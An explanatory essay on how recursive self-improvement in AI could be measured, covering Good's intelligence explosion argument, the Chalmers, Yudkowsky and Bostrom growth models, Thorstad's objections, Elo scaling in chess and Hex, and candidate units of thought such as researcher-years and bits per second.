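# Measuring Cognitive Improvement in Recursively Self-Improving Systems: Units and Metrics

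## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would a measure of it measure?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to a system, or to its successors, make further improvement faster or easier. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual picture is a program that helps design and train a better program, which then helps make the next one. The process might die out, keep a steady pace or speed up, depending on how large each improvement is and the resources it requires. Researchers can count the chips, working hours and arithmetic operations that go in, but they have no agreed unit for the resulting cognitive gain, which is the increase in problem-solving ability from one version of a system to the next.

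### Good's argument

The best-known statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that some later quotations omit.

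Good's argument ranks each machine above the one before it but doesn't specify by how much. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor 150, the next 175 and the one after that 187.5, so that each gain is half the previous one. Every machine in the series designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 200. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it may not if new ideas become harder to find or some scarce input holds up the loop.

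Good offered figures for cost and, roughly, for value, but he gave no unit for intelligence and used only the word "better". He thought it fairly probable that, if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He put the worth of such a machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further cognitive gain results when cognitive work goes into improving cognition. He called these gains returns on cognitive reinvestment.

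### What the term covers now

Good wrote of machines that design other machines. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, popularised it and may have coined it. He applied it to what he called a seed AI, a program built to understand and modify itself. Today's AI developers mostly train a new model instead of having the old one edit its own code, so "self" is now used more loosely to include successor models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the phrase in a purely structural sense, in which AI contributes to AI research and the resulting systems contribute more.

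Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he compared the wording of nearly thirty publications from Good onwards and found that most of their terms had been coined once and never reused. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic gave a strict definition in June 2026, reserving the phrase for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In his newsletter the same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI laboratories. According to a METR research note by Whitfill and Cunningham, some people use the term even more loosely, for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make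 growth faster than exponential.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group in October 2026 that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members soon found that they needed to agree on what they meant by the term. One question was whether it covers cases where people still perform some of the steps and AI only speeds up the rest, which Conitzer says already seems to be happening.

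The definitions also require different evidence. Counting any feedback as recursive self-improvement requires only one sound demonstration that AI helps engineers build AI, while insisting on full autonomy requires a record of which steps people still perform. Neither requires measuring how much ability improved. The growth definition does, and so does Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the capability to improve. Cunningham and his co-authors avoid the disputed term in their technical work and instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth whose rate keeps rising while outside inputs such as human labour stay constant.

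### Inputs, ability and return

A measure of recursive self-improvement could record what goes into each new version, what that version can do, or how much ability each unit of input added.

The main inputs are researchers' time and computation. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures its rate. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day. A thousand such chips perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, and a hundred chips take 1,000 days to perform the same amount.

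Developers use computation both to train a model and to run it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data and goals. This is done once per version, whereas running the finished model, called inference, takes computation at every use. Research also takes computation, for trial runs whose results never reach a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. By that estimate, counting only the final run as the input to a new model would miss nine tenths of the input.

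Ability is what the finished version can do. Any statement of ability must specify how much computation the version may use on a task, because the same trained model can often do better with more. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore compares systems by the performance they can reach with each amount of work, given equal outside hints. This makes the comparison fair but leaves open what scale to use for performance. In *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself*, a popular account of the feedback loop, Financial Express says that an AI that becomes 10% smarter would, in theory, become 10% faster at making itself smarter. Both percentages are meaningful only if there is a scale on which an AI can be 10% smarter.

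The return is the ability gained per unit of input. Recursion in the strong sense depends on how the return changes from one generation to the next, and the return can move in the opposite direction from the other two quantities. Suppose a hypothetical program's ability is the number of theorems it proves from a fixed list of 1,000, with a fixed limit on computation for each. People build the starting version, which builds version 1, and each version then builds the next, up to version 3.

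| Version | Computation spent on building it (10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) | Theorems proved | Gain over the version before | Gain per 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 200 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 500 | 200 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 560 | 60 | 12 |

Between versions 1 and 2, computation quadruples, ability rises and the return halves. Between versions 2 and 3, computation falls to an eighth of its version 2 level, ability rises by a smaller amount and the return more than doubles. Charts of computation, ability and the return would therefore have different shapes.

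The measured gain also depends on which input is in the denominator. If people put 20 researcher-months into version 1 and 10 into version 2, the gain per researcher-month rises from 5 theorems to 20, even though the gain per FLOP fell by half over the same step. Sunehag describes this pattern at AI companies that hand research work to machines, where total computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls. Progress then speeds up in calendar time if human effort was what held it back, even though each improvement takes more computation.

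Chip-making is a real example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density and research effort both rose enormously, but the return per researcher fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level if density is counted in doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to counting it that way.

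We also can't tell from a change in the return what caused it. Version 3 may have been easy to build because version 2 was good at building AI systems, or because an easy improvement had not yet been used. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three quantities that a single figure for the return would combine: how much a rise in ability increases research productivity, how much harder further improvement becomes as ability rises, and how long a gain in ability takes to speed up research.

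Sunehag sets two conditions for "positive recursive gain". The old version must have helped to produce the new one, and the new one must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer would need, or a larger improvement with the same resources. He judges each step against the system that produced it because a fixed level of performance can become easier to reach without the next advance becoming any easier. In the theorem-prover example, version 1 gained 200 theorems beyond the first 300 for version 2, and version 2 gained 60 beyond the first 500 for its successor. To apply the test to version 2, somebody must decide whether those 60 theorems are comparable with the 200. If the list runs from easy to hard, the 60 may well be the greater achievement, but counting theorems can't show whether they are.

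### Logarithms, bits and kinds of growth

Amounts of computation span so many powers of ten that people usually work with their logarithms. A logarithm is the number of times one multiplies by a chosen base to get from 1 to a given number. The logarithm of 1,000 in base 10 is 3, and the logarithm of 8 in base 2 is also 3. Numbers between 0 and 1 have negative logarithms, so the logarithm of 1/8 in base 2 is −3. On a logarithmic scale, each step of a given size multiplies the amount by the same factor.

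If a model's score rises with the logarithm of its training computation, then going from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP adds as many points as going from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>. The return per tenfold increase is constant, but the return per FLOP falls to a tenth at each step, because each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

Base 2 also gives the bit, the unit of information. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. More generally, if someone gave a statement probability *p* beforehand, the information in it is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, a formula Good used in his 1965 paper. Learning that a one-in-eight event has happened yields 3 bits, and a one-in-1,024 event yields 10. Each extra bit halves the probability, so even extremely unlikely events correspond to a modest number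 of bits.

Growth is linear when a quantity increases by the same amount in each period, as in 100, 110, 120. It is exponential when the quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each period, as in 100, 110, 121, so each doubling takes the same time. Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Faster-than-exponential growth, which many writers call superexponential, curves upward on the same chart because the growth rate rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

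Faster-than-exponential growth comes in two easily confused kinds. In the first, successive doublings might take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. The growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity is finite on every date because the total time taken by the doublings also grows without limit. In the second, each doubling takes half as long as the last, for example 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5, so infinitely many doublings fit inside 24 months. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called these cases "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions, terms included in the definitions that Cunningham collected. Cunningham and his co-authors reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than Good's usage. No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice such a curve describes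 a period that ends when some input runs short.

The word "explosive" sometimes refers only to a high growth rate. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, defined explosive growth in 2021 as world output rising by more than 30% a year. An economy growing at a steady 40% a year would meet that definition while growing only exponentially. A quantity that doubled in 40 years, then in 30, then in 20, would be growing faster than exponentially, but few people would call its growth explosive.

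## Why does the claim of an intelligence explosion depend on the unit?

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Bacteria and bank balances have an obvious scale because people can count them. Intelligence doesn't, so anyone who predicts that it will grow exponentially, or faster, has also chosen a scale for it, often without saying so. Good's argument required only that each machine be better than the last. Later writers turned it into claims about how much intelligence would grow, and such claims can be true on one scale and false on another.

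### Three quantitative versions of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument into premises. He used AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount δ (delta). If every machine can then build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series should eventually reach AI++. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

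If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the series. Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many machines follow. So whether intelligence grows more than a hundredfold or levels off about 21% above its starting point depends on percentages of intelligence.

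Yudkowsky illustrated returns on cognitive reinvestment with a nuclear reactor, though he said he wasn't arguing by analogy. A uranium atom split by a neutron releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, and the neutrons multiply exponentially if it is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for just the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

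Yudkowsky described three cases for AI:

- With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", because most problems take exponentially more computation for each linear gain in performance.
- With *k* slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially.
- With prompt *k* far above 1 there is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI reinvests its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. In support, he argued that human evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each large gain in cognitive ability.

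Self-improvement fizzles if performance rises with the logarithm of work. In that case, *w* units of work return log(*w*), reinvesting that return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and logarithms in base 10, the first result is 3, the second is 3.0013, and later rounds add almost nothing.

However, the expression *w* + log(*w*) adds performance to work, as if one unit of performance could do one unit of work. Suppose instead that each extra unit of performance lets the system do ten times as much work, so that a performance of 3 can do 1,000 units of work. Then the work available in successive rounds is 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and so on, and performance rises without limit, though ever more slowly. Performance is the logarithm of work in both cases, and the only difference is how much work a given level of performance can do. The reactor doesn't have this problem because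 its input and output are both measured in neutrons.

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, gave the third version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. (Yudkowsky uses the same phrase for the ability to hit unlikely targets, which can be expressed in bits.) Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

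Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats intelligence as a single number *I* and assumes that it is a kind of optimization power, so both have the same units. Under this assumption, once the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I* divided by the recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Growth rate of *I* is proportional to | Result |
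|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 1 | Linear growth |
| Stays constant | *I* | Exponential growth |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | *I*<sup>2</sup> | Infinite *I* on a finite date |

In Bostrom's explosive model, recalcitrance, the effort required per unit of intelligence, falls. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nobody can tell whether recalcitrance is rising or falling without first deciding what counts as one unit of intelligence.

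### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items it ranks. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the runner-up finished a second or an hour behind the winner. Any other numbers that keep the same order would work as well.

On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. Warming from 10 to 20 °C is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30 °C, and the two changes are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero on each thermometer is a convention, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which don't have a ratio of two.

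A ratio scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so ratios have meaning as well. A stone that weighs twice as much as another in grams also weighs twice as much in pounds.

Good's statement that each machine is better than its maker needs only an ordinal scale. We need an interval scale to say that the gains are shrinking, and a ratio scale to say that each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker or that intelligence grows exponentially. Thorstad makes a related distinction between absolute and relative growth. Going from 1 to 2 is the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3, and the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but is steady in relative terms.

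Suppose four versions of a program, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test that only ranks them. We could just as well replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, or with 2 raised to the power of the score.

| Year | Score | Logarithm of the score | 2 to the power of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 256 |
| Growth | Exponential | Linear | Faster than exponential |

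All three columns describe the same programs in the same order on the same dates.

Changing the unit can also turn a series that flattens out into one that doubles. If successive versions of a program answer 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of the questions on a test correctly, the gains halve each time and the score can never pass 100%. But the versions make one mistake in every 2, 4, 8 and 16 questions, so the number of questions per mistake doubles each time. Someone who needs a reliable program may well care more about the second series.

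Chalmers wrote that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, suppose every machine can build a successor with twice its own score, so that a machine scoring 4 builds one scoring 8, and a machine scoring 8 builds one scoring 16. Doubling the designer's score doubles the successor's score, as the proportionality thesis requires. In base-2 logarithms, the designers score 2 and 3 and their successors score 3 and 4. The second designer's score is now 50% higher than the first's, but its successor's score is only 33% higher than that of the first designer's successor, so the thesis fails.

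Chalmers replied that the argument is interesting only for measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. That excludes contrived scales, but the argument depends on how much more intelligent one system is than another, and intuitions about that are weak. Most people would agree that a person is more intelligent than a mouse, but few have any intuition about whether the ratio is 10 or 10 million.

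He also restated the argument by replacing "intelligence" with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, together with another capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. This deals with the objection that there is no single thing called intelligence, but the argument still needs a scale. His formal definition says that a number measures a capacity if higher numbers go with greater capacity, which is an ordinal condition, though he mentions that one might also want the degrees to correspond. His test for self-amplification then compares ratios of those numbers, so programming ability would need a ratio scale just as intelligence does.

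Rescaling can make even explosive growth look steady. One simple curve of Bostrom's explosive type is *I* = 18/(18 − *t*), where *t* is the time in months. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after nine months and goes to infinity at 18 months. If progress is instead reported as 100 − 100/*I*, the score rises in a straight line from 0, by about 5.6 points a month, to its ceiling of 100 at 18 months. The explosion happens on the same date on both scales, though, and some conditions for self-sustaining improvement also still hold after a change of scale.

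### Chess, where a scale exists

Chess avoids part of the problem because players have an agreed rating system, named after Arpad Elo, and decades of results for both people and machines. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If one player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

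In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Elo is an interval scale. A given difference in ratings means the same odds for beginners as for champions, but the zero is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computation they used. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with an average gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated 200 points per tenfold increase. Exponential growth in computation therefore gives roughly linear growth in Elo, which is the pattern behind the fizzle argument.

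The pattern changes if we convert the same points into odds. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and improves at the average rate that Thompson and colleagues found.

| Computation | Elo lead | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 242 Elo points and multiplies the odds by about four. The expected score rises by 30 percentage points with the first increase, 14 with the second, and about 4 with the third. The odds follow a power law, meaning that they are proportional to a fixed power of computation, here about 0.6. If computation grows exponentially, so do the odds, but at a lower rate.

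Elo ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ (gamma) such that player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ<sub>1</sub>/(γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>). Elo is a constant times the logarithm of that strength, so whenever Elo rises with the logarithm of computation, strength must follow a power law in computation, as Neumann and Gros (2022) stated in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength has no upper limit, although the win rate against any fixed opponent can't exceed 100%.

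In the board game Hex, whether the returns to computation rise or fall depends on the scale used to measure skill. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs modelled on AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. The best programs gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, so the return on each additional FLOP falls when measured in Elo. But a gain of 500 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 18, so the return per FLOP rises when measured in odds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the Elo gain per tenfold increase was the same for every board size Jones tried.

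The rise in Hex stops on any scale when a program plays perfectly. The chess figure comes from comparing different programs, which had better algorithms as well as more computation, so it doesn't show what one program gains from a faster machine. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion FLOP/s and had a rating of around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. At the average slope, that drop in computation would lower the rating by about 170 points. Deep Rybka 3's rating was instead about 500 points higher, though the two ratings may not be strictly comparable.

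Odds are useful to someone who bets on games, and Elo is convenient for ranking players over a wide range, but neither is the correct scale for chess ability. For recursive self-improvement, we would want to know how a program's ability affects its capacity to design better programs, and a chess program has no such capacity.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Many critics deny that general intelligence is a coherent idea or that machines will soon reach the human level. He grants both for the sake of argument and gives five reasons to doubt the growth:

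- The claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't shrink at all, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
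- Growth runs into physical limits such as energy, heat and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence rises less than proportionally with quantities such as processing speed.

The bottleneck and the physical limits depend least on the choice of scale. Seconds and joules are ratio units, and a limit on energy is the same whatever test people use for intelligence. But these are limits on speed and hardware, so we would still have to know how ability depends on both to work out where the limits would stop its growth.

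Thorstad's fifth reason depends heavily on the scale. He cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance, and he challenges defenders of the explosion to name a plausible metric that has grown exponentially. One candidate is a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent. Programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which multiplies those odds by about 1.24 a year, or doubles them roughly every three years. The narrower claim that performance grows less than proportionally with computation does hold for chess on this scale, because the programs' computation grew faster, by 38% a year. It doesn't hold for Hex over the range where play was still improving.

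Thorstad also appeals to intuition about size, but whether a large ratio sounds absurd can depend on what it measures. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he thinks many readers will find it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. I expect the same readers would accept that a top chess program of 2019 would be an overwhelming favourite against one from 1957. At a gain of 37.6 rating points a year, the odds are about 670,000 to 1.

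Still, not every kind of improvement is exponential on a useful scale. American weather forecasters' average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the forecasters' computing power grew 48.2% a year, which would multiply it about 50 million times over that period. Skill, measured as one divided by the error, less than doubled. We could define a scale on which forecasting skill grew exponentially, but forecasters would have no use for it. Chess odds, by contrast, are useful because they predict how often a player will win.

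Thorstad raises strong objections to Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that a relatively small difference in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case early in the history of computing can't show that returns will stay high over many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, but neither of them can settle that without a scale for design ability.

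Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance has a similar gap. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, approximately in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and improvements in software. Thorstad answers that transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and he cites the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found. By Hoffman's account, Bostrom acknowledged that chip-makers were using more resources. The example therefore doesn't show that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

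Thorstad shows that two leading defences of the intelligence explosion don't support the growth they assume. His five reasons don't establish his stronger conclusion, that the balance of evidence is against the hypothesis and that its falsity should be uncontroversial. He accepts that they don't make an explosion physically impossible, and the reason that bears most directly on intelligence depends on the choice of scale.

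### Yudkowsky on definitions

Eleven years before Thorstad's paper, Yudkowsky answered a different kind of sceptic, who defines self-improvement in a way that makes an explosion impossible. One such definition, by Mahoney, requires an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Yudkowsky accepts that, under this definition, self-improvement provably grows only with the logarithm of time. Another, by Bringsjord, counts a machine as self-improving only if it can turn itself into a hypercomputer, a theoretical device that computes things no ordinary computer can.

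Yudkowsky replied that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." He imagined a program that works on its own code for a week, then figures out how proteins fold and uses the answer to build molecular machinery. He thought any definition of self-improvement that excludes this program is the wrong one. A proof about Kolmogorov complexity rules out an explosion only if powerful technology requires a machine to raise its Kolmogorov complexity in isolation, and he considered that condition plainly false.

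The choice of scale doesn't change what a machine can do. If it can design a working chip in an afternoon, it can do so whether we record its progress as 1, 2, 4, 8 or as 0, 1, 2, 3. Gradual progress on a logarithmic scale is therefore not reassuring by itself, since a small step may separate a machine that can't do something dangerous from one that can.

But the reply doesn't support any particular forecast. When a curve's shape depends on a convenient choice of scale, an exponential curve is no better evidence of an explosion than a logarithmic one is of a fizzle. Likewise, saying that *k* exceeds 1 for AI is a physical claim only if someone specifies the input, the output and how to compare them. The reply also doesn't address Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and energy, which are already about physical reality.

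Yudkowsky didn't claim to have the missing specification. He listed cases in which returns had been logarithmic, linear or exponential, including chess ratings, chip-making and human evolution, and concluded that no single law covers them all. He suggested studying kinds of growth closer to what people can observe. For chess, that would mean modelling how programs improve with computing resources and the total time engineers spend on the algorithms.

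## Is there a unit of thought?

A unit of thought would need three properties that let electricity companies bill in kilowatt-hours. Amounts would have to add up, just as ten kilowatt-hours from one power station and five from another make fifteen. One thinker's unit would have to be able to replace another's, as a kilowatt-hour from a dam can replace one from a gas plant. The size of the unit also couldn't depend on the task, just as a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whether it heats a bath or drives a train.

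A unit of thought would make Yudkowsky's *k* as well defined for AI as it is for a reactor. Researchers could state how many units went into building a system and how many the system then contributes to building its successor. The obvious candidates are time spent thinking, information processed, IQ points and steps of reasoning.

### Researcher-years

Managers already budget research in researcher-years, or one person's work for a year. For minds that might run faster than ours, the equivalent is the subjective year, a year as the thinker experiences it. A mind running at ten times human speed experiences ten subjective years in one calendar year.

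Suppose one researcher would finish a project in ten years, and a team of ten would finish it in two. The lone researcher would spend 10 researcher-years and the team would spend 20. If a researcher-year were a fixed amount of thought, the same project would need two different amounts. Saying that the team wasted half its time would make the lone researcher the standard, and many projects are too big for anyone to finish alone.

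A manager also can't tell from the two figures what a hundred people would achieve. The results for one person and for ten would fit if about 1.1 years of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, but they would also fit if each tenfold increase in staff cuts the calendar time to a fifth.

| Researchers | Calendar years, if 1.1 years of work can't be divided | Researcher-years | Calendar years, if ten times the staff takes a fifth of the time | Researcher-years |
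|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 0.4 | 40 |

Yudkowsky calls the part that must happen in sequence "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also points out that the chip-maker Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, and infers that Intel expects its best future discoveries to depend on earlier ones. The inference is a little shaky because, as Carl Shulman suggested to him, Intel may be waiting for discoveries elsewhere.

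A researcher who thought ten times as fast would finish the ten-year project in one calendar year, if nothing else delayed the work. Ten ordinary researchers would also put in ten researcher-years during that year, but they would still need another year to finish. So ten researcher-years of thinking can achieve more when one person does all of it than when ten people divide it equally.

But subjective years are worth less when thinkers have to wait for things in the outside world. If half of a ten-year astronomy project is spent waiting for telescope time, thinking ten times faster only shortens it to five and a half years. A ten-year project in pure mathematics might take one year. Yudkowsky thinks most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the limit, as they are in astronomy and high-energy physics, laboratories would run them all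 night.

He also believes that science as a whole gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he admits he is judging most fields from a distance. This may be because problems have become harder or because discoveries have to come in order, and either would slow down AI researchers too. Human institutions may also use extra people badly. In that case, the exchange rate between years and people partly measures bureaucracy, and the rate for a population of AI systems could be quite different.

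### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Researcher-years and subjective years measure speed and numbers, but not differences in quality between thinkers.

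In 1999 Garry Kasparov played an online chess game against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team with advice from another master. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, even though, according to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its best individual members.

However, most of those voters were too weak to add much, and Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum. He conceded that this weakens the evidence substantially. The game suggests that a crowd can outplay its best member, but we can't calculate from it how many ordinary players equal one Kasparov.

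There may be no fixed number of ordinary thinkers equal to one exceptional thinker, because the number depends on the problem. Suppose a problem requires a single idea, and an exceptional thinker has an even chance of finding it within a year. If each ordinary thinker has an independent chance of one in a thousand over the same year, it would take 693 of them to match that. If each has a chance of one in a million, it would take about 693,000. If none of them could find the idea, no number would be enough. The same exceptional thinker might be worth only one or two ordinary ones at proofreading.

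Unlimited time doesn't straightforwardly make up for quality either. Yudkowsky suspects that some people can't understand linear algebra at all. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could simulate John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's standard example of a genius, by following rules on an endless paper tape. The tape would contain von Neumann's reasoning, but the person still wouldn't understand linear algebra. Time can replace quality here only because somebody else has supplied the program, and even then the simulation would take absurdly long.

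Bostrom argued that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. That makes them equal in what they could ultimately bring about, but it doesn't establish how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of another today.

Adjusting for brain size isn't enough to account for differences in the quality of thought. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brains work. Among people, brain size and measured IQ have a correlation of only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may affect both. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice the average, but his brain doesn't seem to have been even twice the average size.

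### Ten bits per second

Information already has a unit, the bit, and bits from independent choices add up. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their method compares what a person might have done with what the task required:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of the person's actions, the average number of bits needed to identify which action the person takes. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context *C*, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person performs the task perfectly, the context determines every action, so *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero.

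An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Random letters would carry more information per keystroke (five bits with 32 equally likely keys), but typists copy them much more slowly.

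The same method works for tasks that involve little movement. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected figures for many other activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
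|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

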